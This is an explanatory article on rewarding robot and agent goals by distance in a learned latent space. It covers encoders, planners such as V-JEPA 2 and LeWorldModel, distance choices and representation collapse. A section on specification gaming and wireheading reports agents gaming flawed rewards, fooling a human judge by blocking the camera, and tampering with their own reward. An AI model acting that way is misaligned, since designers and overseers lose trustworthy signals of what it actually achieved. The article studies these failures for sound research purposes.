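# Goals Specified as Distances in a Learned Latent Space, and How Reinforcement Learning Agents Exploit Them

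## Goals, rewards and learned latent spaces

A latent-distance reward scores how close a robot or software agent has come to a goal given as a picture or a sentence. A trained neural network turns the goal into one vector and the current camera image into another, and the score rises as the distance between them shrinks. Researchers had the method running on a real robot arm by 2018, and in 2026 it is used with much larger models. The method is appealing because nobody has to write a program that checks whether the robot has finished the task. But the robot is rewarded for matching vectors, which can match even when, for example, a cup it was supposed to move is in the wrong place. The method resembles an older idea from AI theory, that an agent's goals should refer to its model of the world rather than its raw sensor readings, because an agent can fake sensor readings.

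### Reinforcement learning, states and observations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives information about its surroundings and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number. The policy is the rule that maps this information to an action. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as high as possible on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. The designer's intentions affect training only through the reward. If the designer wants a tidy room but the reward is the number of closed drawers, training produces a policy for closing drawers.

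A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as a second input, so the same network can push a cup to the left or to the right depending on the goal, whereas an ordinary policy learns only one task. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the simplest form of the matching reward, which is one if the agent has reached the goal state and zero if it has not. Computing this reward requires some way of telling which state the world is in.

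The state is the full set of facts on which the task depends, such as where the cup stands, whether it is upright and how far each joint of the arm has turned. An observation is the data from the sensors. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot as having only indirect access to the state of the world, through its cameras and joint sensors. This hardly matters for the reward in a simulator, because the simulation program can look up the cup's coordinates, but no such record exists for a cup on a real table.

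### Why designers give goals as pictures or sentences

Writing a reward by hand for a task on a real table therefore requires measurements, and each quantity needs its own instrument, so a new task means new equipment. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that used thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to detect the state of a door. For some materials the approach is nearly unworkable. According to *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), rope or cloth would need a sensor on every part, and food or granular material would be even harder to measure. Outside the laboratory, as *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes, the robot has to get its reward from the sensors it already carries, usually a camera.

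A picture of the finished task is then a natural way to state the goal. It has the same form as the robot's own observations, and it has the same number of pixels however many objects are on the table, whereas a list of coordinates would have to change length. A sentence is even easier to supply. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, found that most of the reward models in their survey take the goal as language, and they described the drawbacks of each form. Sentences leave out physical detail ("put the cup near the edge" does not specify how near). Pictures include that detail, but someone has to make them, and a change of viewpoint, lighting or furniture can make it harder to compare them with what the robot sees. Goals written as small programs are precise, but they need state variables that are seldom available in a real room.

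The obvious reward for reaching a goal picture, the pixel-by-pixel difference between it and the current picture, works badly, partly because large objects fill more pixels than small ones and so account for most of the difference. Ebert and colleagues described the usual result, in which the arm and its shadows dominate the score, and the planner (the search that picks the robot's actions) matches the arm to its position in the goal picture but ignores smaller objects. The score also barely reflects how far a small object has to travel. On a plain table, once a cup no longer overlaps its outline in the goal picture, the pixel difference is about the same whether the cup is ten centimetres away or forty.

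*Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the pixel score hurt planning in a simulated pushing task. The robot had to push one of three objects 10 cm, to within 1 cm of its place in a goal picture that showed the objects but no robot. The planner used the simulator's own physics, so prediction errors could not explain failures. Over 100 tasks, planning with the pixel score succeeded in 16%, while the same search succeeded in 95% when the comparison left out the robot's body. The search had exploited the pixel score by moving the arm out of the camera's view, which removes many mismatched pixels at once. A goal picture without an arm is a hard case for pixel differences, but including the arm risks the failure that Ebert and colleagues reported, and leaving the robot out of the comparison does not stop a large tray or a shadow on the table from affecting the score.

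### Encoders and latents

An encoder is a trained network that turns an observation into a vector, called a latent. The latent space is the space of all such vectors. Training is meant to place similar situations close together in this space, even when their images differ in thousands of pixels.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, trained their encoder together with a second network that rebuilt each picture from its latent, which forces the latent to keep most of what the picture shows. On a simulated pushing task, the policy learned faster with a reward computed from latent distance than with one computed from pixels. The idea spread quickly in research on agents that set their own goals. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists four works that learn goal vectors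 from target images and compute the reward with a fixed measure of distance between vectors.

A latent can be shorter than the input it encodes, but it need not be. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta on planning for robot arms, cuts each camera image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and gives every patch a vector of 1,664 numbers. An image of 240 by 320 pixels becomes about half a million numbers, more than the image itself contains, so the benefit cannot lie in compression alone. The designer needs a space in which distances reflect differences that matter for the task. That is much less certain, since neither of these encoders learned from labels that marked the object to be moved as the part of the picture that matters.

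### The cup and the photograph

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a fixed camera, and the designer wants it to push a cup to a particular spot. The designer sets the cup on that spot by hand, takes a photograph with the robot's own camera, and puts the cup back where it was. The photograph goes through the encoder once. The vector that comes out is the goal embedding, and from this point on it is all that remains of the designer's wish. Each new camera image goes through the same encoder, and the closer its latent lies to the goal embedding, the higher the reward. (With a goal sentence, a text encoder supplies the goal embedding, and the rest of the arrangement stays the same.)

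The robot can use this number in two ways. It can learn a policy through reinforcement learning over many attempts, as in the work of Nair and colleagues, or it can plan with a world model, a learned model that here predicts the future latents that follow from the robot's actions. The planner tries many sequences of pushes in the world model and picks the one whose predicted final latent is nearest to the goal embedding. Planning minimizes the distance instead of maximizing a reward, but both methods compare a latent with the goal embedding.

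The planning version is close to what current systems do. Zholus and colleagues made each goal image for their tests on a real arm by running the arm through a set motion and placing the object by hand. They then gave the robot only that image, with no intermediate steps. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it elsewhere. The year before, in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), arms in two laboratories had handled cups and boxes the same way, but picking and placing required three goal images in sequence: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object set down.

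### Outcome, observation and latent

The cup example contains three things that are easy to confuse. The outcome is what the designer wants: this cup on that spot, presumably upright and with the coffee still in it. The observation is the photograph that represents the outcome. The latent is the vector that represents the photograph, and the reward depends only on latents.

Hu and colleagues treat a camera image as a projection of the robot's state and the state of everything else in the workspace, which helps explain how an observation can differ from the outcome. A projection loses information. A full cup and an empty one can produce the same image, and so can any two positions of a cup that the gripper hides from the camera. Zhang and colleagues add that images that look alike can mean different things depending on what the robot did before. A projection also combines the outcome with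 everything else in view. The photograph of the cup on its spot also shows an arm in some pose and that afternoon's light, and nothing in the image identifies the pose or the light as incidental.

Faults can enter at every step from the designer's wish to the number that the robot receives:

- Between outcome and photograph, the picture may leave out something the designer cares about, or include accidents such as the pose of the arm as though they were part of the goal.
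- Between photograph and latent, the encoder may lose the position of the cup, and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, point out that training a model to predict latents does not explicitly encourage it to keep what control requires.
- Between latents and distance, two vectors may lie close together although the robot still has a long way to go, which You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, found even in a simulated navigation task where the latents did retain the agent's position.
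- If training continues to change the encoder, a goal embedding computed last week may no longer match the latent that the same photograph would give today.
- When the robot plans, the latent nearest to the goal embedding is only a predicted one, and the prediction may be wrong.

An agent rewarded for reducing latent distance can still achieve the intended physical outcome. Nair and colleagues trained a real robot arm to push a puck to a target. They had no record of the puck's true position during training, so their published learning curve shows the latent-distance reward rather than the puck's distance from its target. They measured the final distance by hand. Over 15 trials, it averaged 4.5 cm, compared with 14.9 cm for a comparison method that worked on raw pixels throughout. The reward had led the robot roughly where its designers wanted, but the rising learning curve alone could not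 have shown this. Confirming it required a measurement that did not depend on the camera image or the encoder.

### Specification gaming and wireheading

An error in a reward is worse than an error in a thermometer reading because training searches for whatever scores well. That search can find a false positive, a state that scores as the goal without being the goal, and better search makes this more likely. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slightly wrong reward where a weaker one would have stayed closer to the task.

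Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. In one example, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. Specification gaming exploits a flawed measure like this one but leaves the measuring process alone. In wireheading, the agent raises the measured reward by interfering with that process instead of acting on what it was meant to measure.

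In the cup example, it would be specification gaming if the arm matched its pose in the photograph, left the cup where it was, and scored well because the encoder gives the arm more weight than the cup. It would be wireheading if the arm held a print of the photograph in front of the lens, a simple version of the delusion box from theorists' thought experiments. A better encoder might prevent the first failure, but it wouldn't prevent the second if the print were good enough.

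Krakovna and colleagues draw the boundary differently, counting reward tampering as one part of the problem of specification gaming. They use "reward tampering" for an agent's interference with its own objective, as when a system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward high. There is still good reason to separate the two problems, because even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would need protection against tampering with its implementation, as a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* notes. Some cases are hard to assign to either problem. In one that Krakovna and colleagues describe, an agent learning to grasp from human feedback moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that the person judging the video thought it was grasping the object. The agent left the camera and the judge's computer untouched, but it changed the view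 rather than the object.

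## How a distance in latent space becomes a reward

How designers train the encoder, and when the distance counts, depends on whether the agent is learning a policy or planning with a world model. During training, a policy usually receives a reward based on the distance at every step, while a planner usually counts the distance only at the end of a plan. The formulas are nearly identical, but they can lead to different behaviour.

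### Training a policy on imagined goals

Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals (RIG), a 2018 method from Nair and colleagues, has an encoder that is tiny by current standards, but it contains every part of a latent-distance reward in a simple form.

Training starts with the robot moving at random and storing its camera images, 100 for a simulated reaching task and 10,000 for each of the harder simulated tasks. These images train a variational autoencoder, whose encoder network compresses an image and whose decoder network rebuilds it. For an image s, the encoder outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over latents, with a mean μ(s) and a variance σ²(s) for each coordinate. Training balances the error in the rebuilt pixels against a penalty for distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian centred on zero. The penalty packs the latents into one region with few gaps, so a random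 point there tends to decode to a plausible picture. After training, RIG uses only the mean as the latent, so e(s) = μ(s).

This packing lets the robot practise without anyone supplying goals. Before practice begins, RIG fits a Gaussian to the latents of the training images. At the start of each attempt, it draws a random point from this Gaussian and treats that point as the goal embedding. No photograph of the goal exists, which is why the goals are "imagined". The policy receives the current latent and the goal embedding and chooses an action, and the robot then earns

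r = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

where s is the image after the action, g is the goal and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. (For an imagined goal, the sampled latent simply takes the place of e(g).) The reward is zero at a perfect match and negative everywhere else. When a person later supplies a real goal picture, the encoder turns it into a goal embedding and the policy runs as it did in practice.

Early attempts mostly miss their goals, but they still produce useful data. If the arm pushed the cup left while the goal was on the right, the stored transition (the image before, the action, the image after) still shows correctly what that push does. RIG therefore relabels the old transition with a new goal and recomputes the reward, which takes no robot time. Half of the new goals come from the fitted Gaussian and half from states that the robot reached later in the same attempt. In simulated pushing,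 this mixture beat either source alone, and training without relabelling was clearly worse than using either one. With relabelling, a real arm learned to reach in about 10,000 samples, or an hour, and to push a puck in about 25,000. However, relabelling makes training depend more heavily on the encoder, because if the image after a push is encoded wrongly, every reward recomputed from that push carries the same error.

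### Why a short distance means a probable goal

There is also a probabilistic argument for the RIG reward. The Gaussian that the encoder outputs for an image s assigns a probability density to every latent, including the goal embedding z_g. Its logarithm is

log q(z_g | s) = −½ Σ (z_g,i − μ_i(s))² / σ_i(s)² − Σ log σ_i(s) + constant

where i runs over the coordinates of the latent. The first sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is straight-line distance after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. If the variances are the same for every image, the second sum is a constant too, and the state with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is exactly the state that makes the goal latent most probable. If all coordinates also share one variance, Mahalanobis distance is just Euclidean distance on another scale.

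A real encoder's variances change from image to image, so the equivalence is only approximate; Nair and colleagues' equation omits the second sum. "Probable" here means probable under the encoder, and this probability doesn't measure how likely the cup is to be on its spot.

Mahalanobis distance is the natural reward under the probability argument, yet plain Euclidean distance worked much better in simulated pushing. Nair and colleagues suspected that very small variances were producing enormous rewards. If a coordinate is 0.1 away from the goal, it contributes a scaled gap of 0.1 when the standard deviation is 1, but a gap of 10 when the standard deviation is 0.01, which is enough to outweigh all the other coordinates. The probability argument therefore explains why it is reasonable to reward a latent distance, but people use the Euclidean version because it performed better in experiments.

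### Searching over actions

A planner needs no practice with a goal, because it chooses its actions after it receives the goal. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact recent example, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which is a model trained to predict latents instead of pixels. An encoder with about 5 million parameters turns a 224×224-pixel image into a latent of 192 numbers. A predictor with about 10 million parameters then predicts the next latent from recent latents and an action.

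The two networks learn together from recorded episodes that contain images and actions but no rewards. For Push-T, a standard simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, the training data was 20,000 expert episodes. The training loss is the squared distance between the predicted next latent and the actual one, plus a regulariser that stops the encoder from mapping every image to the same point. After training, the networks stay fixed while the system plans.

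The cost of a plan is

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the predicted latent after the last of H planned steps. To find a cheap plan, LeWorldModel uses the cross-entropy method, a search that samples many plans and repeatedly concentrates on the best ones:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw 300 action sequences, each five steps long, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
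3. Run each sequence through the predictor, feeding every predicted latent back in as the next input, and compute the cost of the final one.
4. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences and reset the Gaussian to their mean and variance.
5. Sample again from the new Gaussian, for up to 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on the other tasks.
6. Execute the mean of the final Gaussian, take a new image and start over.

A plan has five steps, each covering five simulator steps, so it extends 25 simulator steps ahead. On Push-T, one plan can involve 9,000 candidate sequences and 45,000 predicted latents, and the search takes less than a second. The method does not guarantee the best plan, and it gets harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows.

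The search compares the predicted outcomes of thousands of plans, but the agent carries out only one. The plan with the smallest predicted distance to the goal may be the one that moves the block best, or a prediction error may have made its distance too small. Replanning limits the effect of prediction errors because the next search starts from a real image. It cannot fix an encoder that fails to represent the block, because the same encoder processes the new image.

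LeWorldModel did better on Push-T than two earlier latent planners, with a success rate 18% higher than that of PLDM, another JEPA trained directly from pixels. Its weakest result was on the simplest task, Two-Room, where both earlier planners beat it. In this task, a dot has to pass through a door to reach a target in another room. A linear probe (a small model trained to read a known quantity from the latent) recovered the dot's position from both LeWorldModel and PLDM with a correlation of 0.996. Maes and colleagues therefore suspect that the predictor or the planning procedure caused the weak result. The tests were fairly easy. In Two-Room and two of the other tasks, the goal image came from 25 steps after the starting image in the same recording, which is exactly as far ahead as one plan extends.

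### Planning with frozen encoders

The second of those earlier planners, *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), uses DINOv2 as its encoder. DINOv2 is a vision model pretrained on a large collection of images, and *DINO-WM* keeps its weights fixed, training only the predictor on recordings of the task. The planner again uses the cross-entropy method to minimize the squared distance between the final predicted latent and the goal embedding.

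DINOv2 can describe an image with one vector for the whole image or a separate vector for each patch. DINO-WM uses 196 patch vectors of 384 numbers each. It succeeded in 90% of 50 Push-T trials, but only 44% when the same planner used the single vector. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the single vector loses spatial detail. However, LeWorldModel uses a single vector of only 192 numbers, and it outperformed DINO-WM on Push-T in the 2026 comparison, even when DINO-WM also received readings of the agent's own position and movement. So a single vector can hold enough information for this task, at least if the encoder has learned from the task itself. DINO-WM did slightly better on a three-dimensional cube task, but LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster.

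The search method mattered nearly as much as the encoder. Because the predictor is a neural network, a planner can follow the gradient of the cost instead of using the cross-entropy method, adjusting the actions to reduce the distance. But a search can get stuck before it reaches a low distance. When neither method could replan, gradient descent succeeded in 28% of Push-T trials, compared with 86% for the cross-entropy method.

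V-JEPA 2 is the largest of these systems. Its encoder has up to a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video. A predictor with 300 million parameters then learned from under 62 hours of robot recordings while the encoder stayed frozen. The encoder turns each image into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers in all. The planning cost is the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in all of these numbers.

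The planner typically sampled 800 actions in each of 10 rounds, planned only one step ahead, executed the best action and then planned again. Planning took 16 seconds per action. The arm reached a target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and with its three goal images it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%. These rates are averages over two laboratories with 10 trials each, so differences of about ten points mean little.

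*V-JEPA 2* also maps the cost for one reaching task. The correct action was a movement of about 10 cm, but the cost was lowest at about 5 cm in the same direction. This error does little harm because the robot replans after every action and can cover the remaining distance later. Camera placement caused more trouble. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had no clear way to infer the directions of movement from the image, and the developers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

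The same experiments suggest that the distance formula alone does little to determine how well a planner works. The developers also built a planner around Cosmos, a video-generation model, and computed the distance to the goal in that model's own latent space. It took four minutes per action and never succeeded in picking up and placing the cup, whereas V-JEPA 2 did so in 80% of trials in the same laboratory. The comparison is imperfect because Cosmos was slower, which limited its planner to a tenth as many samples.

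### Choosing the distance and when it counts

| System | Encoder | Distance | When it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIG (Nair and colleagues) | Trained first, then updated as the policy learns | Euclidean | Every step |
| DINO-WM (Zhou and colleagues) | Pretrained on images, frozen | Squared Euclidean | End of the plan |
| V-JEPA 2 (*V-JEPA 2*) | Pretrained on video, frozen | L1 | End of the plan |
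| LeWorldModel (Maes and colleagues) | Trained with the predictor, fixed during planning | Squared Euclidean | End of the plan |

Each of the three planners measures its cost with the same kind of distance that trained its predictor. The choice of distance matters because different distances can rank the same two outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose that moving the cup off its spot changes 10 numbers in the latent by 1 each, while a shadow across the table changes 1,000 numbers by 0.02 each. The L1 distance is 10 for the misplaced cup and 20 for the shadow, so an L1 planner would prioritize removing the shadow. The squared distance is 10 for the cup and 0.4 for the shadow, so a squared-distance planner would prioritize putting the cup back. Squared distance is not always safer, because a few large differences can dominate it, and those could describe the gripper instead of the cup.

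Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 minus the ratio of their dot product to the product of their lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine distance is zero, so anything the encoder expresses through the length of a latent has no effect on the reward. If the encoder scales every latent to length 1, both distances give the same ranking, because the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance.

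The planners score only the final state of a plan, whereas a policy trained with RIG collects reward along the way. For example, one three-step path might stay at distance 3 from the goal throughout, while another moves away to distance 5 for two steps and then arrives at 0. A planner that minimises the final distance chooses the second path, but one that minimises the average distance chooses the first (3 against about 3.3) and so avoids the detour that reaches the goal. Averaging does favour plans that arrive early, and the final distance does not account for what happens before the last step, such as a glass being knocked over and out of view.

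A final-state cost permits detours only if the plan is long enough to reach the goal. V-JEPA 2 planned one step ahead, so it chose whichever action made the next image most like the goal. Picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere requires movements that this rule would not choose, so the developers supplied intermediate goal images. They propose longer planning as a way to remove the need for these images. When Zholus and colleagues gave the robot only a final goal image, it still failed in most of its pick-and-place attempts.

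The last choice in the table is whether the encoder keeps changing. RIG updates its encoder because a better policy reaches places that the random movements never did, and the encoder's output for unfamiliar images can be arbitrary. Updating the encoder improved performance, but it also changes the rewards the policy learns from. A frozen encoder keeps the rewards fixed, but it cannot adapt to an object it represents badly.

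### Dense and thresholded rewards

A dense reward changes with every change in distance. A thresholded reward is 1 if the distance ‖z − z_g‖ is below some value ε and 0 otherwise. *Wish You Were Here* (Davchev, Sushkov et al., 2021) used a thresholded reward to train simulated robot arms, including a pair that had to plug an audio jack into a socket. The paper used the simulator's state measurements instead of camera images, but the reward has the same structure.

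The cup shows how the two forms can disagree. Suppose an attempt lasts ten steps and the robot can behave in one of two ways. In the shortcut, the arm goes straight to its pose in the goal photograph and leaves the cup slightly off its spot, which gives a latent distance of 0.6 from the first step to the last. In the detour, the arm first moves around behind the cup, at a distance of 2.0 for eight steps, and then pushes it into place, at a distance of 0.2 for the last two. The total rewards, without discounting, are:

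| Behaviour | Dense reward | Threshold ε = 0.5 | Threshold ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −6.0 | 0 | 10 |
| Detour | −16.4 | 2 | 2 |

The shortcut earns more of the dense reward than the detour, even though it never puts the cup in place. With a threshold of 0.5, the detour earns more. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the shortcut a false positive, and it then earns far more than the detour. The detour would also earn more of the dense reward if the attempt were long enough. If the cup stays on its spot, the detour gains 0.4 per step on the shortcut after step eight, and its total overtakes the shortcut's after step 36. A planner that scores only the final state would choose the detour if its plan extended to the ninth step.

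Thresholds make learning harder because an agent at distance 0.6 and an agent at distance 6 both receive no reward. An agent that never crosses the threshold by chance therefore can't tell when it is improving. Relabelling largely avoids this problem by treating a failed attempt as a success for some other goal. Davchev and colleagues drew those other goals from successful demonstrations. With 55 demonstrations, their agent inserted the jack in 79% of attempts, compared with 18% when the replacement goals came from later in the agent's own attempts. Both versions used the same thresholded reward, so the gain comes from better practice goals and is not evidence that thresholds work better than dense rewards.

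Davchev and colleagues also warn that an agent can be within ε of a target configuration and still have failed to insert the plug. To allow for this, their method draws the goal for each new attempt from a growing collection of final states from successful insertions, so success is not defined by a single configuration. More importantly, the latent threshold scores only the relabelled goals, while a separate reward from the simulator determines whether the plug is in. A false positive in latent space can therefore spoil some of the training, but it cannot count as a finished insertion. A robot with only a camera and a goal photograph has no separate reward to check whether it has succeeded.

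### What encoder training keeps and drops

No choice of distance or threshold can recover information that is missing from the latent. The encoder's training objective largely determines what information the latent contains, and none of the common objectives includes the task.

Training an encoder to reconstruct images favours features that affect many pixels. An encoder like RIG's is likely to keep the pose of the arm and the lighting, because the decoder would otherwise get large areas wrong. It is much less likely to keep a small puck, because leaving it out makes only a few pixels wrong, and the penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian adds pressure to drop details that contribute little. There is some evidence that reconstruction also hurts planning. When Zhou and colleagues trained the DINO-WM predictor partly on the error in decoded images, success on Push-T fell from 92% to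 80%. The encoder was frozen in both versions, so this result concerns what the predictor learned.

Contrastive training moves the latents of matching examples together and those of non-matching examples apart. The encoder therefore tends to keep whatever distinguishes non-matching examples and drop whatever varies between matching ones, so what the latents encode depends on how the matches are chosen. Davchev and colleagues used a related method that aligns demonstrations in time. It takes a moment in one demonstration, finds the nearest latent in a second, and then finds the latent in the first that is nearest to that one. The encoder is trained so that this round trip ends where it began. The resulting latents have to encode how far the task has progressed, but can drop differences in how each demonstration got there. On the robot-arm tasks, they performed nearly as well as hand-designed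 features and better than latents from a variational autoencoder.

Latent prediction, the objective behind V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, favors an encoder that keeps what the model can predict and drops what it cannot. *V-JEPA 2* gives the exact position of every leaf on a tree as an example of detail that a pixel-predicting model must predict but a latent-predicting one can ignore. A survey, *World Models* (2026), describes JEPAs as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. Predictability follows from the training loss, but relevance doesn't. Afternoon light, for example, is very predictable from one second to the next but irrelevant to the cup. If the lighting differs between recordings, an encoder could well keep it, because it helps to tell latents apart and is easy to predict.

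In the cube task, the probes that Maes and colleagues trained recovered the cube's position well but its orientation poorly, for LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM alike. Turning a cup so that its handle faces the right way would therefore do little to reduce the distance a planner measures in those latents. On Push-T, a linear probe recovered the block's angle from LeWorldModel's latents with a correlation of 0.90, and a non-linear probe with 0.99, so the latents contained the angle but not in a simple form. The planner subtracts one latent from another directly, without a non-linear probe, so a quantity that the encoder has kept may still have only a weak or uneven effect on the distance.

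## When the encoder maps different states to the same point

### Total collapse

A JEPA's prediction loss has a perfect solution in which the latents contain no information at all. Let z_t be the latent of the image at step t, a_t the action taken there and p the predictor. The loss is

L = ‖p(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

If the encoder outputs the same vector c for every image and the predictor outputs c for every input, the prediction and its target are both c. The loss is then zero, the minimum for a squared distance. Maes and colleagues state that the prediction loss leads to this outcome, called total representation collapse, when nothing else opposes it.

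Training pushes latents closer together long before different states map to the same point. If every latent shrinks to a tenth of its length and the predictor adjusts to match, the loss falls to a hundredth of its old value, but the model predicts the world no better. A falling prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is improving.

Under a constant encoder the goal embedding is also c, so every state is at distance zero from every goal. The cup on its spot, the cup on the floor and an empty table all have the same embedding as the photograph. A dense reward, −‖z − z_g‖, is then zero everywhere, so a policy has nothing to learn from, and a planner that samples 300 action sequences scores them all equally.

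A thresholded reward fails in a more misleading way. Zero is below any threshold ε, so the agent receives the full reward at every step, whatever it does. If the designer also measures success by latent distance, the success rate is 100% before the agent has learned anything. The same can happen if the latents shrink without collapsing to a point. With ε = 0.5, a state at distance 6 from the goal gets no reward, but if all latents shrink twentyfold, the same state is at distance 0.3 and counts as a success. The dense reward would still rank states correctly, because uniform shrinkage preserves the order of the distances.

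### When the goal loss trains the encoder

Collapse can also come from training on the goal distance itself. Some designers train a policy by backpropagation, which computes how each weight in a network affects a loss so that the weights can be adjusted to reduce it. Here the loss would be the squared distance that a planner minimizes, between the predicted final latent and the goal embedding. The designer wants training to reduce this loss by changing the policy. If the encoder's weights can change too, training can also reduce the loss by making the two latents more alike, without changing what the robot does. If the encoder and predictor always output the same point, the loss is zero even though the robot hasn't moved the cup.

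Ordinary reinforcement learning does not by itself train the encoder to move other states onto the goal, because the reward is a plain number and no gradient runs back through it to the encoder. When gradients do run through the world model, the usual protection is a stop-gradient, which treats a computed value as a constant when calculating weight updates. It must cover the latents of both the current image and the goal, because if it covers only the goal embedding, the encoder can still learn to move everything else onto that point. The predictor's weights must also stay fixed for this loss, or the predictor could learn to predict success after any action.

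The systems in the previous section avoid the problem by giving the encoder its own loss. RIG trains its encoder to reconstruct images, so the policy affects the encoder only through the images the robot collects. LeWorldModel's weights are fixed once planning begins. Separate losses prevent this problem, but the prediction loss can still collapse the encoder before anyone has chosen a goal.

Many JEPAs use stop-gradients inside the prediction loss too. They treat the target latent as a constant and often compute it with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. This changes the path of training and tends to prevent collapse in practice, but a constant encoder still has zero loss. Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind these methods is limited because in general they do not minimize any well-defined objective.

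### What each remedy guarantees

One way to prevent collapse is to freeze a pretrained encoder, as DINO-WM does, so that training can't change it. The other remedies add a loss that penalizes an encoder for mapping every state to the same point.

If an encoder trained by reconstruction maps every image to the same latent, the decoder can only produce one picture. The error is lowest when that picture is the average of the training images, and it then equals the variance of the pixels. The encoder can reduce this error only by passing on information about the image, which need not include information about a small object.

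Contrastive training trains a model to identify which of N candidates matches a given latent. A constant encoder maps all the candidates to the same point, so each gets probability 1/N and the loss is log N, the same as for random guessing. Any feature that separates the match from the other candidates (the negatives) lowers the loss, including lighting if the negatives come from other recordings.

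Variance-covariance terms act on the latents directly. The variance term penalizes any coordinate that varies too little across a batch of images, which rules out a constant encoder. The covariance term penalizes correlation between coordinates, because otherwise they could all encode the same feature. PLDM, the older JEPA that LeWorldModel beat on Push-T, uses such terms in a seven-part training loss. Maes and colleagues describe that loss as unstable and hard to tune.

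LeWorldModel replaces most of those parts with one, the Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularizer (SIGReg). It pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing directly whether a cloud of points in 192 dimensions is Gaussian is difficult, so SIGReg draws 1,024 random directions, projects the latents onto each one, and measures how far each one-dimensional result departs from a standard bell curve. The regularizer is the average of these measurements:

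SIGReg(Z) = (1/M) Σ T(Z u_m)

where Z is the set of latents, u_m is one of the M directions and T is the Epps–Pulley statistic, a standard test of whether numbers follow a bell curve. The justification is the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions that match along every direction are the same distribution. A constant encoder fails along all of them, because its projections have no spread. (The Gaussian shape also bears on identifiability.)

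The mathematical guarantee covers the ideal case in which the latents match the Gaussian exactly in every direction. Actual training uses a finite batch and a finite number of directions, and it balances SIGReg against the prediction loss. More importantly, the guarantee concerns how the latents are distributed, not what they represent. Given a thousand recordings of the cup task, each in slightly different light, an encoder could output a vector for the light and nothing else. Because the light stays the same throughout a recording, the predictor can copy the current latent forward with no error, and because the light differs between recordings, the latents can still fill a Gaussian. Both losses are then as low as they can be, even though the latent contains no information about the cup.

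*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) describes this as a general weakness of JEPAs, which can achieve a low prediction loss by representing only slowly changing features such as backgrounds and camera position.

### Partial collapse on SLIM

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a partial collapse of this kind in the LeWorldModel design. They wanted to test planning towards goals given as sentences, which requires scenes with several objects to choose between. Push-T has only one object, so they built SLIM, a simulated table seen from above, where a small disc pushes small coloured objects into coloured zones.

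SLIM has four difficulty levels. At the easy level, the disc only has to reach a zone. At the medium level, the disc, the object and the zone lie on a line, so a straight push is enough. The hard level offsets them so that the disc has to steer, and the very hard level puts them far apart. The simulator determines success from the true positions at the end of each attempt, so a collapsed encoder can't raise the score by shrinking its distances.

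The model that succeeded in 98% of Push-T attempts succeeded in 3 of 1,200 on SLIM. The SLIM tasks were solvable, since a hand-written controller with access to the simulator's state solved every scene at the first three levels and 28% of the very hard ones. With three times as many steps, it solved all of the very hard scenes.

Four measurements point to the encoder:

- A probe that tried to read the disc's position from the latent was wrong by 163 pixels on average, in a frame 512 pixels wide. Always guessing the average position gives an error of about 165. The error for the objects was 168.
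- When Strohm and colleagues fed 32 random actions into the predictor from the same starting latent, the predictions hardly differed. The variance across actions, divided by the squared distance that the latent moved, was 0.0004, compared with 0.67 for the same design on Push-T.
- Over ten steps, the prediction error was 12.4 times the distance that the true latent moves in one step. Copying the current latent forward would have given a ratio of about 10.
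- Among 1,000 random plans, the standard deviation of the planning cost was only 0.1% of its mean.

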